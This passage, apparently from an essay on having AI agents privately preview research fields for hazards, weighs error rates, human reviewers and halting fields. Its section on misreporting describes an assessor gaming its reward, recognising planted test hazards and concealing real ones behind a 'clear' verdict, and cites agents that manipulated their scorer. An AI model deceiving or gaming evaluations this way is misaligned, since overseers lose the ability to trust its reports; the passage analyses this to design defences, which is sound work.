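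The system may also pass by remembering the answer. A model asked to explore nuclear fission has read about the atomic bomb, so a "hazard" verdict would not show that it could have made the discovery. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem with their invented puzzle, and operators could do the same by hiding invented dangers in a simulated world. This would fairly test how thoroughly the agents search, though an invented danger may be easier to recognise than a real one.

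Using a second system is closer to what Ord and colleagues recommend. Suppose two systems each have the decision model's error rates and leak probability, and the council stops if either reports "hazard". If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent of hazards, and the preview's value rises from 0.41 to about 0.61, despite more false alarms and a second place from which the finding could leak. But if the second system always makes the same mistakes as the first, the value falls to about 0.34, because the second system adds a leak risk without providing any new information.

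Real systems would fall between these cases. Models from different companies are still trained on much of the same literature, and two teams that both assumed lithium-7 was inert would have predicted too low a yield for Castle Bravo. Operators could make the systems less alike by giving them different methods, such as having one run simulations while the other looks for a general argument, like the energy budget used to rule out igniting the atmosphere.

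Human reviewers can notice things that no one thought to test for, as Nguyen did when he objected to the agent's reasoning. But if they read the records of "hazard" runs, they also learn the recipe for any real hazard. With the decision model's error rates, a programme that previewed 1,000 directions would return 116 "hazard" verdicts, 98 of them false alarms. To clear those 98 directions, reviewers would have to read all 116 records, including those of the 18 real hazards. At the invented leak rate used earlier, 0.5 per cent a year for each person with access, three reviewers would have about a 14 per cent chance of leaking a given finding over ten years. That risk alone exceeds the 13 per cent at which a preview becomes worse than abstention.

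Reviewers could read the "clear" runs much more safely. Of the 884 that the same programme would return, only two would involve a missed hazard. Even those two records might not contain a recipe, because the agents may never have found the danger. The reviewers could still see whether the agents had given up after five hours or swapped in easier data. Since people are about to enter a cleared field anyway, letting a few reviewers look first adds little exposure. Their review would catch some of the mistakes that do the most harm in the decision model, but it would not help scientists whose harmless field had come back "hazard".

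Reviewers who see everything may also disagree about what counts as a hazard. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral candidates graded the harmfulness of AI answers to 173 high-risk scientific questions, spending about an hour and a half on each. Their agreement on a single score for overall harm was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was higher when they separately scored how usable an answer was (0.81) and how much it added to public knowledge (0.77).

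A preview could use this finding without revealing anything more. The assessor would score usability and novelty separately inside the seal, combine the scores by a published rule, and release only the result. In Li and colleagues' study, agreement on a combined score of this kind was 0.83. This makes the grade more consistent, but graders can agree and still be wrong.

### If the system misreports what it found

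Besides making honest mistakes like those described so far, a system might report a verdict that its own findings contradict. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, including systems that satisfied an objective as written but not as intended. An assessor trained on how its verdicts turned out could easily do the same. Nobody would pursue the directions it called hazardous, so only its false "clear" verdicts could be discovered, and it might learn to return "hazard" whenever it was unsure. An assessor rewarded for the useful research that followed its verdicts would instead have an incentive to return "clear".

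Misreporting is easier when the report is only one word. A scientist who fakes a paper has to invent data, make the figures agree with them and hope that nobody tries to repeat the work, while an assessor could hide a hazard just by reporting "clear".

Some evidence suggests that today's research agents are more often careless than dishonest. After reading the logs and code in the two case studies, the researchers found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. Luo and colleagues likewise found no deliberate misuse of measures. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to manipulate the system that would score them. In each case, investigators knew what had happened because they could examine records that a preview would keep sealed.

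Planted hazards are a weak defence against a system that can recognise a test, because it could report every planted hazard and still hide a real one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes hiding an evaluation from capable models as increasingly infeasible, and gives this as one reason for telling its agents that they were being evaluated.

Deliberate concealment becomes relatively more important as honest mistakes become rarer. Suppose a system misses 0.1 per cent of hazards by accident, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it passes every test and then conceals every real hazard. On average, concealment would then cause about ten times as many missed hazards as accidents would, so improving the system's scientific ability would hardly reduce the total.

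Operators can make concealment harder by using agents from one developer and an assessor from another, since both would then have to err in the same direction for a known hazard to come back as "clear". For some questions, a simple program that compares a simulated result with a fixed threshold could replace the assessor. Engineers could read every line of it beforehand, though the agents could still give it false results. Having people read the records of a random sample of "clear" runs also helps, because a concealed hazard may have left traces there. A reviewer who found such a hazard would learn something dangerous, but that is better than a whole field discovering it after a false "clear".

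### Giving up a field without being told why

Suppose the council tells a group of virologists that the verdict on their field is "hazard". With the decision model's numbers, about five in six such verdicts are false alarms, so the virologists would be right to think that their work is probably harmless. The council would also be right to stop it, because a one-in-six chance of losing 200 is far worse than giving up a benefit of 1. But this is hard to explain to people who are losing their careers, particularly if they can't examine the evidence and think the council's numbers are wrong.

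When some scientists voluntarily gave up work on mirror life, they could read and dispute the published reasons for doing so. Even a warning with good reasons may be dismissed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned against launching it. The paper describes NASA's response to them as disdainful. NASA knew what the engineers were worried about, and a warning without reasons would be even easier to dismiss.

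Supporters can reply that no one can wait for certainty before deciding. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. A council that ignored every verdict it couldn't check would in effect be choosing open research. This gives the council a good reason to take a warning seriously, but it doesn't give the virologists any reason to trust this particular system.

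Forecasters usually earn trust by being right, and a preview can earn it that way only in part. Each time people explore a cleared direction without an accident, they test a "clear" verdict, but most directions would have been harmless anyway. If the verdicts were worthless and 2 per cent of cleared directions hid a hazard, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of exploring 149 of them without finding one, so the record would be weak evidence until people had explored roughly 150. Correct "hazard" verdicts add nothing to the record, because people who obey the warning don't find out what would have happened.

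The council could make a halt easier to accept without opening any files. Before the run, it could publish its definition of a hazard and the system's results on planted hazards and known harmless fields. It could pay for the researchers to move into neighbouring work. It could also give each halt an end date, after which a better system would reassess the field, and allow appeals to a second system, as long as it limited the number of questions people could ask.

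The scientists would probably be more persuaded if a few respected colleagues read the findings and said the danger was real. James Frank's audiences accepted something similar when they heard that the Livermore bomb design would have worked but didn't see it. But those colleagues would then know the recipe for life, and if the council needed such witnesses for every field it closed, more and more people would know dangerous secrets.

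Without such witnesses, some scientists would refuse to stop. A council that controls only its own grants can't prevent them from taking their work to another funder or another country. They would leave knowing that the AI system had reported a hazard, and they would be among the people best able to find it.
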